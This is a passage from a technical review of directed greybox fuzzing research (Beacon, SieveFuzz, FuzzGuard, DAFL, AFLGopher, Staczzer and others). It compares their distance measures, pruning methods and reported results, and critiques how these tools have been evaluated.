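An ordinary interval analysis of the last condition in the example shows that `w` is above 10, `x` below 40 and `v` below 60. It gives no bounds on `y` or `z`, because the tests on them compare variables with each other. Beacon keeps the relation `v == y - x` and uses it once it has intervals for `v` and `x`. Since `y` equals `v + x`, it must be below 60 + 40 = 100. Then `2*y` is below 200, and so is `z`. This technique, which Huang and colleagues call relationship preservation, allows Beacon to stop a run with `z` at 500 that the ordinary analysis would let through.

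An interval analysis also loses information where branches meet. In the example, `w` must be below 5 on one branch and above 25 on the other. The only single interval that contains both ranges is the whole number line, so an ordinary merge leaves no condition on `w`. Beacon instead keeps the two ranges as separate alternatives. Because the number of alternatives could grow very quickly, it allows only a fixed number at each point. Huang and colleagues call this method bounded disjunction.

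When the number of alternatives exceeds a set limit, Beacon merges those whose merger admits the fewest impossible values. Suppose the limit is two and the ranges are below 5, from 25 to 40, and above 55. Beacon merges the last two because that admits the values from 40 to 55, which is a smaller range than the 5 to 25 that merging the first two would add.

Huang and colleagues set the limit to five. With a limit of 20, the analysis of Binutils took 20 hours instead of 43 minutes, and the share of executions that Beacon could stop rose only from 90.4% to 90.8%. With a limit of 50, the analysis ran out of memory.

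Beacon then inserts an unconditional stop on each branch from which no path in the graph leads to the target. It also inserts a check of a variable's intervals after the statement that assigns the variable. Beacon first rewrites the program so that each variable is assigned only once, which makes one check per variable enough. It skips any variable that depends on only one other, so in the example it checks `u` but not `v`.

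To measure how much the checks slow programs down, Huang and colleagues ran programs with the checks in place but didn't let them stop any runs. The programs took 5.7% longer on average and at most 9.8% longer.

### What soundness guarantees

An analysis is sound here if it rules out only runs that cannot reach the target. Huang and colleagues claim that Beacon's analysis is sound, so pruning with it should not discard any run that would trigger the bug.

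The guarantee holds only if the analysis includes every variable that the program could change through a pointer and every function that an indirect call could reach. Beacon relies on a pointer analysis to find them. If that analysis misses an edge in the call graph, Beacon may place an unconditional stop on the only path to the target. A missing edge does less damage in AFLGo. It leaves blocks without a distance, but inputs can still pass through them by chance.

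Soundness also applies only to individual runs, not to the search as a whole. The input "ok" can't reach line 10 of the ten-line program, but changing its first byte gives "Hk", which can. A fuzzer needs failed inputs like "ok" to mutate into ones that can reach the target, so a pruning tool should stop the run but still let the fuzzer use the trace up to that point.

### Beacon's results

Huang and colleagues compared Beacon with AFLGo on 51 known vulnerabilities in 14 programs, with ten runs of up to 120 hours for each. Beacon reproduced all 51, and AFLGo reproduced 17. On average, Beacon stopped 82.94% of its executions early and was 11.50 times as fast as AFLGo.

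The Beacon paper presents its average speed-up of 11.50 as an improvement over existing directed fuzzers, but the figure comes from the comparison with AFLGo alone. Hawkeye, another directed fuzzer, was not open source, so its times were taken from its own paper. By those figures, Beacon was 1.1 to 5.7 times as fast as Hawkeye on a handful of Binutils bugs. The speed-up over AFLGo also varied widely. For the 17 bugs that both tools reproduced, the reported times give ratios from 1.2 to 26, with a median of about 4. For the other 34, the speed-up is only a minimum, because nobody knows how long AFLGo would have needed.

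Saved execution time alone probably can't explain the largest gains. On one bug in Libming, Beacon stopped 86% of the executions. If all runs would otherwise have taken equally long and stopped runs took no time, that would make the fuzzer about seven times as fast, but it was at least 68 times as fast. Either the stopped runs would have been far longer than the others, or pruning also changed which inputs the fuzzer kept and mutated. The second explanation is plausible, because the fuzzer no longer finds new coverage in code past the point where a run is stopped, so it no longer keeps inputs that reach that code as seeds, which would lead it away from the target.

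Much of the benefit comes from the conditions on values. Without them, Beacon can only stop runs that enter code with no path to the target. Huang and colleagues found that the full tool was 1.1 to 18.4 times as fast as this reduced version. Removing just relationship preservation or just bounded disjunction made Beacon up to about five times slower.

Beacon changes only the program being tested, so it can also work with undirected fuzzers. With Beacon's checks, AFL reproduced the bugs 6.31 times as fast as without them. The speedup was 11.86 times for AFL++, an extended version of AFL, and 10.92 times for Mopt, which adjusts how often AFL uses each kind of mutation. Pruning can therefore direct a fuzzer even if the fuzzer doesn't measure distance to the target.

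The analysis before fuzzing can take almost five hours, which can cancel out most of the time saved on easy bugs. On the XML bug 2017-5969, the analysis took an hour and a half and the fuzzing took 10 minutes, so the total was only slightly shorter than AFLGo's two hours.

Huang and colleagues also used Beacon to test patches for known vulnerabilities. It found 14 incomplete fixes and 8 new bugs, while AFLGo found 6 incomplete fixes. The developers confirmed all of Beacon's findings, and 10 received CVE numbers.

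### Pruning by the graph alone

*One Fuzz Doesn't Fit All* (Srivastava, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simpler form of pruning called tripwiring. Its tool, SieveFuzz, ignores the values of variables and ends a run when the program enters a function that can't come before the target in any execution.

The functions that can come before the target include some whose calls don't lead to it. Suppose `main` in the ten-line program called `log` once before calling `parse`. No calls lead from `log` to `reply`, but every run would now pass through `log` and return from it on the way to line 10. SieveFuzz would have to leave `log` open, so it could no longer stop the run on "ok". Beacon could still stop that run, because it works with blocks and would put its stop in block 8.

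SieveFuzz, which also doesn't measure distance, extends AFL++, a fuzzer that tries to cover as much code as possible. It leaves open only the functions relevant to the target, so AFL++ searches there. To handle missing edges, SieveFuzz records indirect calls as they happen and updates its list of open functions. If the target seems unreachable at the start, it fuzzes without restrictions until it observes a call that opens a path. These updates took less than six seconds in 24 hours of fuzzing.

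Srivastava and colleagues tested SieveFuzz on ten bugs in nine benchmark programs, with ten 24-hour runs per bug. It closed off 29% of the functions on average, ranging from 8% to 54%. SieveFuzz triggered the bug in an average of 7.1 runs out of ten, compared with 5.2 for AFL++ and 5.0 for AFLGo. They could compare it with Beacon on only seven bugs, partly because Beacon's compiler pass crashed on one program. On those seven, SieveFuzz succeeded in an average of 8.7 runs out of ten and Beacon in 5.4. SieveFuzz triggered bugs 47% more consistently and 117% faster than the three other fuzzers on average.

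The paper also reports up to 99 times Beacon's throughput, meaning inputs executed per second. That figure comes from one program, on which SieveFuzz executed 793 inputs per second and Beacon 8. Over the seven bugs, the mean ratio is 23.5 but the median is 1.3, and Beacon was faster on two. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the gap to the overhead of Beacon's checks. That is hard to reconcile with the overhead of at most 9.8% that Huang and colleagues measured, so some other difference between the tools or their setups probably contributes.

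Srivastava and colleagues also chose targets that favour their method: bugs that a program can reach without using much of its other code. In the image library JasPer, where SieveFuzz could close only 8% of the functions, Beacon found the bug in all ten runs and SieveFuzz in six. They report a "strong" correlation of 0.30 between the share of closed functions and SieveFuzz's advantage over AFLGo, but a correlation that small, over at most seven bugs, is weak evidence.

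### When pruning closes the way to the bug

Beacon never found three of the seven bugs. Srivastava and colleagues inspected the programs it had produced and found that in all three cases Beacon had removed code the fuzzer needed.

Two of the bugs are in tiffcp, a tool for copying TIFF images. The program passes a comparison function to a C standard library routine, which then calls it. Beacon's call graph lacked this indirect call, so its analysis wrongly concluded that the function could not lead to either bug and pruned it.

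The third bug is in an interpreter that collects statements in a loop. The faulty code is in the `else` branch of a conditional, and a run can trigger the bug only after taking the `if` branch in an earlier iteration. Beacon classified the `if` branch as unable to reach the target and blocked it. The loop leads from one branch to the other, so a correct analysis of the graph should have kept both. This looks like an error in Beacon rather than a weakness of necessary conditions. Either way, the fuzzer can run for days and find nothing, with no sign that Beacon has made the bug unreachable.

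SieveFuzz can also miss bugs because it starts pruning as soon as it has identified one path to the target. If the bug needs a different path, through an indirect call in a function that has been pruned, SieveFuzz will never execute that call and so never discover the path. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this problem but didn't observe it in their tests. Niddodi, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *TOPr*, report a related failure in the image library giflib, where SieveFuzz missed a memory leak in an hour of fuzzing because it had not discovered two indirect calls on the path to the leak.

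TOPr uses function types to resolve indirect calls, as *AFLGopher* does. For pruning, wrongly including a call is safer than missing a real one, because it leaves some useless code unpruned instead of pruning code that the fuzzer needs.

Niddodi and colleagues report that, on 24 benchmarks, TOPr's throughput was 73% higher than AFLGo's and 222% higher than SieveFuzz's. These averages imply that SieveFuzz ran more slowly than AFLGo, which doesn't fit the idea that tripwiring makes fuzzing fast. TOPr triggered bugs only 8% faster than AFLGo, so most of its extra throughput didn't help it find bugs sooner.

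*FGo* allows for edges missing from the graph by ending runs probabilistically. Once a run is in code with no known path to the target, the fuzzer ends it with a probability that rises exponentially. Most of these runs stop early, but some continue and may still reach the target if the graph was wrong.

### Learning which inputs to reject

Beacon and SieveFuzz can stop a run only after it has started. *FuzzGuard* (Zong, Lv and colleagues, 2020) filters inputs before they are run. It trains a neural network to predict from an input's bytes whether the run would reach the target, and AFLGo skips the inputs that the network rejects.

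The network needs examples of both outcomes, but early in a search the fuzzer may not have found any input that reaches the target. For one bug in the image tool GraphicsMagick, the first such input appeared after 22.6 million executions. FuzzGuard therefore uses intermediate goals, the blocks through which every path to the target must pass. For line 10 of the ten-line program, these are blocks 2, 3, 5 and 6. The network can first learn to reject inputs with fewer than two bytes, which never reach block 3, and later those that don't begin with "H". It starts work once it has 50,000 inputs with roughly equal numbers of successes and failures for one of these goals.

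The network can wrongly reject an input that would reach the target, so FuzzGuard has two safeguards. It runs a sample of the inputs from each round of mutation, 5% by default, to get new training data. It also stores the rejected inputs and tests them again whenever it updates the network. A wrong rejection therefore usually just delays an input, though the input is lost if time runs out first. To save memory, FuzzGuard also deletes inputs that the network has rejected dozens of times.

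Zong and colleagues tested FuzzGuard on 45 vulnerabilities in ten programs. On average, 91.7% of AFLGo's inputs missed the target. FuzzGuard rejected 65.1% of all inputs and wrongly rejected 0.02% of those that would have reached the target. They report speed-ups of 1.3 to 17.1 times, averaging 5.4.

Zong and colleagues calculated these speed-ups instead of running separate searches. They recorded all the inputs that AFLGo generated for a bug and ran the network on the same list. They then subtracted the execution time of the rejected inputs and added the time that FuzzGuard needed. In a real search, AFLGo would never have executed the rejected inputs, so it couldn't have kept any of them as seeds, and the later inputs would have been different. The calculation leaves out the effect of losing those seeds. In 25 of the 45 cases, AFLGo used up its 200 hours without triggering the bug, so a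 speed-up there means only that the same unsuccessful inputs would have taken less time.

The error rate of 0.02% may also understate the risk for the inputs that matter most. It is an average over all inputs that reach the target, and most of these probably resemble earlier ones. Zong and colleagues explain that FuzzGuard can wrongly reject an input that reaches the target by a path new to the network. Testers want to find bugs that show only on such paths. The researchers found no crashing input among the rejected ones, but at most 20 of their 45 recordings contained a crash that FuzzGuard could have missed.

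## Other measures of distance and tests of whether distance helps

AFLGo's distance averages over blocks that don't matter, counts a rarely taken branch as a single step, and measures position in the code although many bugs depend on data. Many later directed fuzzers keep AFLGo's loop but replace its distance with one that fixes one of these weaknesses. Their papers usually report large gains over earlier directed fuzzers. Results are much less encouraging in tests that compare the formulas with each other, or directed fuzzers with undirected ones.

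### Choosing which parts of the trace count

The function distance counts every call as one step, regardless of the code around it. Hawkeye, which Chen and colleagues presented in 2018, corrects this. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Empirical Study on the Distance Metric in Guiding Directed Grey-box Fuzzing* that Hawkeye uses the pattern of calls between two functions to get a more precise distance. It also scores the similarity between the functions a seed executed and those on the call traces that lead to the target, so a seed on a longer but workable route can still get a lot of energy.

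WindRanger (2022) averages distances over only the deviation basic blocks, which can reach the target but have an edge to a block that can't. In the ten-line program these are block 2, where a short message ends the run, and block 5, where a wrong first byte leads to `log`. In the earlier example of compressed messages, WindRanger leaves out the unpacking blocks, because every path through them continues to line 2. A one-byte message then has distance 11, from block 2 alone. A message that unpacks to "ok" has distance 6, the mean of 11 and 1, so it correctly ranks as nearer.

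Loops can still make distance measures misleading. *DAFL* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the Flash library Libming, where a loop reads a file block by block. A malformed file fails the first check in the loop, while a well-formed one passes it but fails a second check further down. The shortest path from the second check to the target goes round the loop again, so the well-formed file is rated farther from the target although it got further through the loop. WindRanger gives the malformed file a distance of 34 and the well-formed one 45. AFLGo ranks them in the same wrong order by a smaller margin, with 34.5 and 36.75.

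### Following the data

DAFL, a fuzzer by Kim and colleagues, replaces the control-flow graph with a def-use graph. The nodes are statements, and an edge leads from a statement that sets a variable to a statement that uses the value. DAFL follows these edges backward from the target to collect the statements that supply the target's data, leaving out those that only supply an address. If the target adds `x` to the value that a pointer `p` points to, DAFL keeps the statements that computed the two numbers and drops the one that set `p`.

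Each statement gets a score for its nearness to the target, where L is the number of steps from the farthest statement:

```
score of a statement = L - (steps to the target) + 1
score of a seed      = sum over the statements it executed
energy               = AFL's energy * (seed's score / average score)
```

In the ten-line program, line 3 passes the message to `parse`, line 6 passes it to `reply`, and line 10 uses it. If each of these counts as one step, the lines score 1, 2 and 3. The input "a" executes none of them and scores 0, "ok" scores 1, and "H0" scores 6. Because DAFL adds scores instead of averaging distances, executing irrelevant blocks doesn't lower an input's score.

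The comparison with "H" in line 5 has no score because it passes no data to line 10, though it determines whether the run gets there. To account for such conditions, DAFL records coverage in every function that contains at least one scored statement, and ignores all other functions when choosing which inputs to keep. In the Libming example, this leaves 4 of 389 functions. Unlike Beacon, DAFL never stops a run, so if its analysis misses something, the fuzzer loses feedback but can still reach the bug.

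How much code DAFL can ignore varies widely. It kept 3 of 1,485 functions in the Binutils tool `strip`, but an average of 875 of 1,787 in `objdump`, where new coverage still leads the fuzzer into a lot of code.

DAFL can leave out a function that matters to a bug, as it did with Libming bug 2018-20427. To trigger this bug, the program must execute an instruction that stores a number in a global array and then another that takes the number out. DAFL left out the function that selects both instructions because it passes no relevant data to the second. DAFL's median time to expose the bug was 12,901 seconds, compared with 4,918 for plain AFL. When Kim and colleagues added the missing functions by hand, DAFL's time fell to 3,802 seconds. DAFL triggered another bug, in the tool `nm`, in only 6 of 40 runs, but after a similar correction its median time was 1,812 seconds. They had to study the bugs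 to know which functions to add, which a tester looking for an unknown bug can't do.

SelectFuzz (2023) likewise takes feedback only from code relevant to the target. In the AFLGopher paper's comparison, SelectFuzz triggered 19 of 20 known bugs, and AFLGo triggered 10.

### Counting hard branches as long ones

*AFLGopher* starts from the observation that inputs rarely take the two sides of a branch equally often. If a function compares a password with a fixed string, the code behind the comparison is one edge away, but a fuzzer may never get there. AFLGopher estimates each edge's feasibility, the share of executions reaching a block that then follow that edge, and uses its reciprocal as the edge's length:

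```
feasibility = (times the edge was taken) / (times its block was reached)
length      = 1 / feasibility
```

Suppose one in 256 inputs that reach line 5 of the ten-line program begins with "H". The edge to block 6 then has length 256 instead of 1, and the edge to block 8 has length almost exactly 1. Under this measure, a route through many easy branches can be shorter than a direct route through a hard one.

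AFLGopher adds up the lengths of the branches along a path within a function. If one input in ten passes each of two branches, their total length is 20. This suits a greybox fuzzer, which can keep an input that passes the first branch and then work on the second. But when the same two branches guard a call, AFLGopher multiplies their feasibilities, which gives the call a length of 100. That would be right for a fuzzer that had to pass both branches at once, so AFLGopher may exaggerate the distance to functions behind several conditions.

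The branches that matter most are usually those that no input has taken yet. They have no count, so AFLGopher uses similar branches to estimate how likely they are to be taken. It traces the variable in each condition back to its source, such as the return value of a memory allocation, and groups conditions whose sources have similar names and types. An untaken branch gets its group's average. For indirect calls, a small neural network uses the preceding function calls to predict how likely each possible callee is. During fuzzing, AFLGopher checks its estimates against new traces and updates the distances when more than 3% of the groups have changed by more than 10%.

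*AFLGopher* supports the grouping with a test on 1,000 conditions. It reports a score of 0.91 on the Adjusted Rand Index, which measures agreement between two groupings, compared with 0.29 for random groupings. These figures need some caution because the index should average about 0 for random groupings, and the paper gives the same pair of numbers for two different comparisons.

In the main experiment, each fuzzer had ten 24-hour runs to reach each of 80 code locations. AFLGopher reached 77, SelectFuzz 27, WindRanger 15, Beacon 10 and AFLGo 7. Adding indirect calls to AFLGo's graph raised its total to 29, so supplying the missing edges helped a great deal. The developers also tested parts of AFLGopher separately. It reached targets 1.52 times as fast as AFLGo with condition grouping alone, 1.40 times as fast with indirect-call prediction alone, and 1.68 times as fast with both. Adding updates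 during fuzzing raised this to 3.76 times, so most of the gain depends on correcting the estimates as the search goes on.

AFLGopher triggered all 20 known vulnerabilities in its evaluation and was on average 5.60 times as fast as AFLGo, a figure that comes from dividing AFLGo's total time of 292 hours by AFLGopher's 52. AFLGo didn't trigger ten of the bugs. Each was counted as 24 hours, and together they account for 240 of the 292 hours, so the result depends heavily on the time limit. On the four easiest Binutils bugs, AFLGopher was slower than AFLGo, partly because it needs about five minutes to collect its first estimates. Eleven of the harder bugs, in four different programs, each took AFLGopher between 3.5 and 4.8 hours, which is odd because times to exposure normally vary a lot. The comparison includes no undirected fuzzer, so it can't show whether AFLGopher would beat one.

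All these methods need a graph of the program. When software is available only as machine code, tools must reconstruct the graph and often get it wrong. BinGo (2025) addresses directed fuzzing for such software.

### Comparing a run with the expected crash

*Beyond Imprecise Distance Metrics* replaces graph distance with a score that counts how many blocks a seed's trace shares with a guidance trace, which describes a run that triggers the bug. The guidance trace can be the call stack at the moment of the crash. In the ten-line program, this stack consists of the calls in lines 3 and 6 and the faulty line 10. The seed "a" shares none of these, "ok" shares one and "H0" shares all three. Seeds with more overlap go first in the queue and get more energy, by the same proportional rule as in DAFL.

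The developers first tested the idea with real guidance traces recorded from inputs known to trigger 41 bugs. They compared call stacks with the complete set of blocks in the triggering run. The complete set contains far more information, but it did better on only 20 bugs and worse on 16, which is not a significant difference. Both versions clearly outperformed AFL, AFLGo, WindRanger and DAFL.

To explain the result, they traced each triggering input back through its mutations to the initial seed. The score fell at least once along 72% of these lineages with the complete set, compared with 26% with call stacks. They conclude that the complete set is too noisy, since one mutation can change many blocks. That is plausible, but the percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because a call stack has few entries and so its score has few chances to fall. A score that never changed would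 get 0%, the best possible result on this measure.

A tester normally doesn't have the call stack of a bug that nobody has triggered, so Staczzer, the tool built on this idea, uses a language model to predict it. It extracts the functions that can lead to the target and gives the model their source code, or lets a coding agent search the code if there is too much of it. In a preliminary test with two coding agents, predicted call stacks scored about 0.72 on F1, which combines the share of predicted entries that are correct with the share of real entries that were predicted, while predictions of the complete set scored about 0.2.

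With predicted call stacks, Staczzer was on average 2.13 to 3.14 times as fast as the five fuzzers it was compared with, including the time spent on prediction. The prediction matters, because Staczzer was only marginally faster than AFL when it instead used every call site that could lead to the target.

The benchmark consists of published vulnerabilities, and many such bugs have crash reports online with complete call stacks. A language model may therefore reproduce some stacks from its training data instead of inferring them, a risk the paper doesn't include in its threats to validity. Staczzer also found ten new vulnerabilities in a recent version of Binutils, which suggests that it doesn't depend entirely on memorized stacks, though the paper doesn't report what AFL would have found there.

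Staczzer, like DAFL, did badly on the Libming bug CVE-2018-20427. It triggered the bug in 18 of 40 runs, while AFL triggered it in a median of 9,846 seconds. The function that stores the number has returned by the time of the crash, so it isn't on the call stack, and Staczzer doesn't favor inputs for executing it.

### Asking about groups of inputs

MC2, by Shah and colleagues (2022), is the most theoretical of these projects. Wen and colleagues summarise it as treating directed fuzzing as a search guided by an oracle. This oracle estimates how many inputs in a given part of the input space reach the target, rather than checking for a crash. The fuzzer can then split the space in two and use the oracle to find out which part has more of these inputs.

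A two-byte input to the ten-line program reaches line 10 only if its first byte is 72, the code for "H". A thousand random inputs with a first byte from 0 to 127 would include about eight that reach it, and a thousand with a first byte from 128 to 255 would include none. The fuzzer keeps the lower half and splits it again. Eight splits isolate "H" among 256 values. In general, if only one of N inputs works, log₂ N splits find it, which is 32 for about four billion inputs.

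The answers are estimates and some are wrong, so a fuzzer that discarded half the inputs after each answer could lose the target after one mistake. It can instead give every input a weight and shift weight toward the half that each answer favours. If each answer's probability of being right exceeds one half by at least a fixed margin, the expected number of questions is still proportional to log N. Singling out one of N inputs takes log₂ N bits, so when each answer carries a limited amount of information, no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

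The fixed margin is the difficult condition to meet. If one input in four billion reaches the target, a thousand samples from each half will almost certainly contain none, and the oracle's answer is no better than a coin toss. The oracle then has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how often inputs pass the earlier branches. This evidence can be wrong in the same way every time, in which case repeating the question doesn't help. The theory's results are also in questions, not executions, so they are a poor guide to running time unless each question can be answered quickly.

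### Does the formula matter?

Wen and colleagues varied AFLGo's distance measure and left the rest of the fuzzer unchanged. They tried three ways of combining distances: AFLGo's reciprocal formula, the ordinary mean, and only the distance to the nearest target. They also tried three levels of detail: counting only function calls, using AFLGo's approximation for blocks, and measuring the actual path through the blocks of each function. They ran each version ten times, for 24 hours each time, on each of six known vulnerabilities.

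Versions with the ordinary mean were on average 1.51 times as fast as those with AFLGo's formula, which Böhme and colleagues had chosen because they expected it to work better. The nearest-target versions were 1.45 times as fast. AFLGo's approximation was 1.04 times as fast as counting function calls alone, and the exact block distance was 1.06 times as fast. None of the differences was statistically significant.

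Ten runs per bug can detect only large differences, so moderate ones may exist. The time to exploitation was also 21 hours, so distance hardly influenced the search on the easier bugs, as in AFLGo's original comparison with AFL. The result for 2018-8807 is more informative because that bug took 14 to 18 hours on average, long enough for the nearest seed to get about 20 times its usual energy. The formulas still made no significant difference. But all the versions used some distance, so the experiment can't show whether AFLGo would have done equally well without one.

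Wen and colleagues also asked whether the nearest seeds produce the input that triggers the bug. They traced each triggering input back to its initial seed, usually through seven generations or fewer. The triggering input seldom came from the nearest seed and often from one slightly farther away. Along most lineages, the distance went up and down instead of falling steadily. They conclude that distance is not a good measure of how hard it is to approach and trigger a bug.

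This is evidence against always choosing the nearest seed, but it doesn't show that distance is useless. Only one seed or a few can be nearest at any time, while the queue may hold hundreds of others. Most triggering inputs could therefore come from the others even if each mutation of the nearest seed had the best chance of success. Settling the question would require comparing the number of successes per mutation at different distances.

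Wen and colleagues also found that the mutations limit progress toward the target. New inputs made from the ancestors of a triggering input were on average only 13% nearer to the target than their parents, with a median of 5%. Even a perfect distance measure would only help the fuzzer choose which seed to mutate. Whether the next input gets closer would still depend on AFL's random changes, so they recommend aiming mutations at the bytes the target depends on.

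### Directed fuzzers against plain AFL

Testing whether distance helps requires a comparison with a fuzzer that doesn't use it, such as AFL. Two of the papers above include AFL in large experiments on the same 41 vulnerabilities, with 40 runs of 24 hours for each fuzzer on each bug. The table gives the number of bugs that each fuzzer triggered reliably, meaning in roughly half of its runs or more.

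| Fuzzer | Directed | Kim and colleagues | *Beyond Imprecise Distance Metrics* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | no | 28 | 23 |
| AFLGo | yes | 25 | 22 |
| WindRanger | yes | 21 | 21 |
| DAFL | yes | 31 | 27 |
| Staczzer | yes | – | 29 |

In both experiments AFL beat AFLGo and WindRanger, and each team's own tool came first. (The abstract of *DAFL* gives leads of 4, 6 and 9 bugs over AFL, AFLGo and WindRanger, but the paper's table gives 3, 6 and 10.) Kim and colleagues compared DAFL with Beacon separately because Beacon doesn't work with AddressSanitizer. In that test, DAFL reliably triggered 23 bugs and Beacon 18. That comparison didn't include AFL, so AFL's 28 bugs under other conditions don't show that it beats Beacon.

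AFLGo spent much of its time on preparation before fuzzing began. On the 20 bugs that every fuzzer triggered reliably, DAFL was 4.99 times as fast as AFLGo and 1.93 times as fast as AFL, including preparation. Counting only fuzzing time, DAFL was 2.69 times as fast as AFLGo and 2.80 times as fast as AFL. By that measure AFLGo was about as fast as AFL, but its preparation made it slower overall. For the tool `strip`, AFLGo prepared for almost an hour and then found the bug in about two minutes.

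DAFL was also 20.08 times as fast as WindRanger on average on these bugs, but this average is misleading because a single bug, 2016-9831, contributes a factor of 328, while the median factor is about 1.5. WindRanger triggered that bug in a median of 46,920 seconds in the earlier experiment and 459 seconds in the later one. Each median comes from 40 runs, so chance can hardly explain a hundredfold difference. The setups must have differed somehow, although the second team followed the first team's benchmark and measurements.

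### What counts as finding the bug

The developers of DAFL later studied this kind of problem in *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024). They reviewed 14 papers and ran five directed fuzzers on 12 bugs, using 30 years of processor time. They found that many papers name a bug by its CVE number without saying which line they gave the fuzzer as a target. Nine of the 14 explained how they decided whether a crash came from the target bug, but only five gave enough detail for others to repeat the procedure. Small changes in that procedure substantially changed the fuzzers' measured performance.

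Results may depend heavily on how a study decides which crashes count as the target bug. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, different versions of AFLGo triggered bug 2018-8807 in Libming in eight to ten of ten runs. In the other two teams' experiments, with 40 runs each, AFLGo never triggered it. Wen and colleagues counted a crash if it disappeared in a patched version of the program. The other two teams used AddressSanitizer, and the *DAFL* paper required the crash to have the same type and line as a known example. A patch can fix more than one bug, so Wen and colleagues may have counted crashes that the *DAFL* rule would reject. The choice of target line or initial seed may also have contributed to the difference.

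*Evaluating Directed Fuzzers* also criticises the statistics. The reviewed papers used between 3 and 40 runs per bug, and many used too few for a method this random. The usual significance test, the Mann–Whitney U test, can't properly handle runs that end without finding the bug, because such a run shows only that finding it would have taken longer than the time limit. The paper recommends survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

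### Against a modern undirected fuzzer

AFL is an old baseline that its developers no longer maintain, and undirected fuzzers have improved a great deal since. Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBAFLGO* that directed fuzzers have missed these improvements because most extend AFL or AFLGo. They therefore rebuilt several directed methods on LibAFL, a modern fuzzing library. The published software, VUSec's *LibAFLGo*, includes the methods of AFLGo, Hawkeye and DAFL. These all share the same program analysis, so differences in the results should come from the methods rather than the surrounding tools.

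AFLGo's original method did better than the newer ones. None of the directed methods could compete overall with LibAFL running without direction.

Geretto and colleagues offer several reasons. One is that modern fuzzers already solve some of the problems that distance is supposed to help with. For example, a technique called CMPLOG records the values that a program compares and copies the expected value into the input. When the ten-line program runs on "ok", it compares "o" with "H", so CMPLOG would try an "H" in that position. The fuzzer passes line 5 almost at once without using the target's location. If a directed fuzzer also computes distances for that branch, the extra computation helps little.

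LibAFL can also run many inputs in one process, which makes each run faster and the relative overhead of computing distance larger. If computing the distance takes 20 microseconds, it adds 2% to a run of one millisecond but 20% to a run of a tenth of a millisecond. Pruning also saves less time on a fast fuzzer, and Geretto and colleagues think the success of pruning tools in earlier papers is probably due in part to slow baselines.

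Developers of directed fuzzers have responded to these criticisms in different ways. The later comparisons don't support Böhme's claim that AFLGo finds the same bugs as AFL sooner. The DAFL team accepted that evaluations in the field are poor and proposed stricter rules for them. The Staczzer team ran each experiment 40 times and included AFL and a recent undirected fuzzer, G²Fuzz, which reliably triggered 24 of the 41 bugs. This is better evidence for direction than most earlier papers provide, but every fuzzer in the experiment builds on AFL, so the results don't answer Geretto and colleagues' criticism. Geretto's team hasn't given up on direction and plans to offer its framework for inclusion in LibAFL so that others can use it to develop better methods.

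Another argument for directed fuzzers is that they suit short tests. Many software projects check every change automatically and can't fuzz each one for 24 hours. *Directed or Undirected* (2024), a plan for an experiment on such checks, argues that directed fuzzers should do better there because they can concentrate on the changed code. Preparation time matters most in these checks because the fuzzer has to prepare again after every change. AFLGo took an hour to prepare `strip`, which would be too long, but DAFL took 58 seconds.

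## Targets that are states, sequences or rules over time

A fuzzer can reach its target line thousands of times without finding the bug there. In the ten-line program, only one byte separates "H0", which reaches line 10, from "Hi", which triggers the overflow.

A run that reaches the target line often needs more than one correct byte to trigger the bug. A use-after-free, for example, is a bug in which a program uses memory it has already freed. To trigger it, a run must allocate the memory, free it and then use it through an old pointer. A run can execute all three lines without harm if the use comes before the free, or if the lines operate on different pieces of memory. AFLGo accepts all three lines as targets but does not account for their order. To do better, the tester has to specify more about the bug than its location, and the fuzzer needs a distance that fits that description.

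### How far a value is from the one it needs

When a branch compares a number with a constant, the absolute difference between them can serve as a distance, called the branch distance. For `x == 42` it is |x − 42|, which is 0 when the condition holds. The first bytes of "z0", "ok" and "I0" are 50, 39 and 1 away from the "H" in line 5, but AFLGo's distance is the same for all three inputs.

A similar distance can measure how close a run comes to triggering the bug. The overflow in line 10 needs a second byte of at least 65, so the distance is 17 for "H0", 8 for "H9" and 0 for "Hi". The bug is that the program never makes this comparison, so the tester has to add the condition by hand. Magma, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, includes such a condition for every bug, called a canary, which becomes true when a run triggers the bug.

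A canary helps little if the run must meet many other conditions first. *Locus* (Zhu, Shen et al., 2026) gives the example of an integer overflow in the image library LibPNG. Triggering it requires a valid file signature, the right layout of the file's sections, particular header fields and an image width of exactly 1,431,655,765. LibPNG contains few explicit checks for these conditions, so a fuzzer has hardly any branches whose distance it could measure.

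Where the checks do exist, a fuzzer can work through them one by one. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Directed Greybox Fuzzing with Stepwise Constraint Focusing*, present a tool called CONFF that repeats these steps:

1. It lists the conditions on a seed's path that could lead to the target and picks the unmet one nearest to it in the graph.
2. It finds out which input bytes affect the compared value, by changing groups of bytes and then single bytes within the groups that matter.
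3. It mutates only those bytes, in a way that suits the type of comparison.
4. If the condition now holds, the new input becomes a seed and the process starts again. If not, CONFF tries the next nearest condition.

Testing groups of bytes first can save a lot of time. In a 10,000-byte image, changing each byte separately takes 10,000 runs. Starting with groups of 100 takes about 200 runs if only one group affects the value.

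On real crashes, CONFF was on average 27.3 times as fast as AFLGo and 23.7 times as fast as Angora. The comparison with Angora is more informative, because Angora also traces conditions back to input bytes but has no target. CONFF's rule for keeping seeds looks risky, though. It adds a seed to the queue only if the seed ranks above the current one, by distance first and then by coverage. Wen and colleagues found that the ancestors of a triggering input often moved away from the target for a generation or more, and CONFF would probably discard some of those ancestors.

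### Events in the right order

In *Constraint-guided Directed Greybox Fuzzing*, Lee, Shim and Lee (2021) let the tester describe a bug as a sequence of constraints, each of which can combine a location with a condition on the data there. For a use-after-free, the sequence could require the run to reach the free and then the use, with the same memory address at both. A fuzzer can then score a run by how many constraints it has met in order and how near it is to the next. Their tool, CAFL, reproduced crashes 2.88 times as fast as AFLGo and did better with more explicit constraints.

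Nguyen, Bardin and colleagues, in *Binary-level Directed Fuzzing for Use-After-Free Vulnerabilities*, concentrate on this one type of bug. Their tool UAFuzz starts from a bug trace, which contains the call stacks at the allocation, the free and the use. It turns them into a single ordered list of locations. They illustrate it with a small program, simplified here:

```
p = allocate memory
if m[0] == "A":
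    p = allocate other memory
if m[1] == "F":
    free p
if m[2] == "U":
    write to p
```

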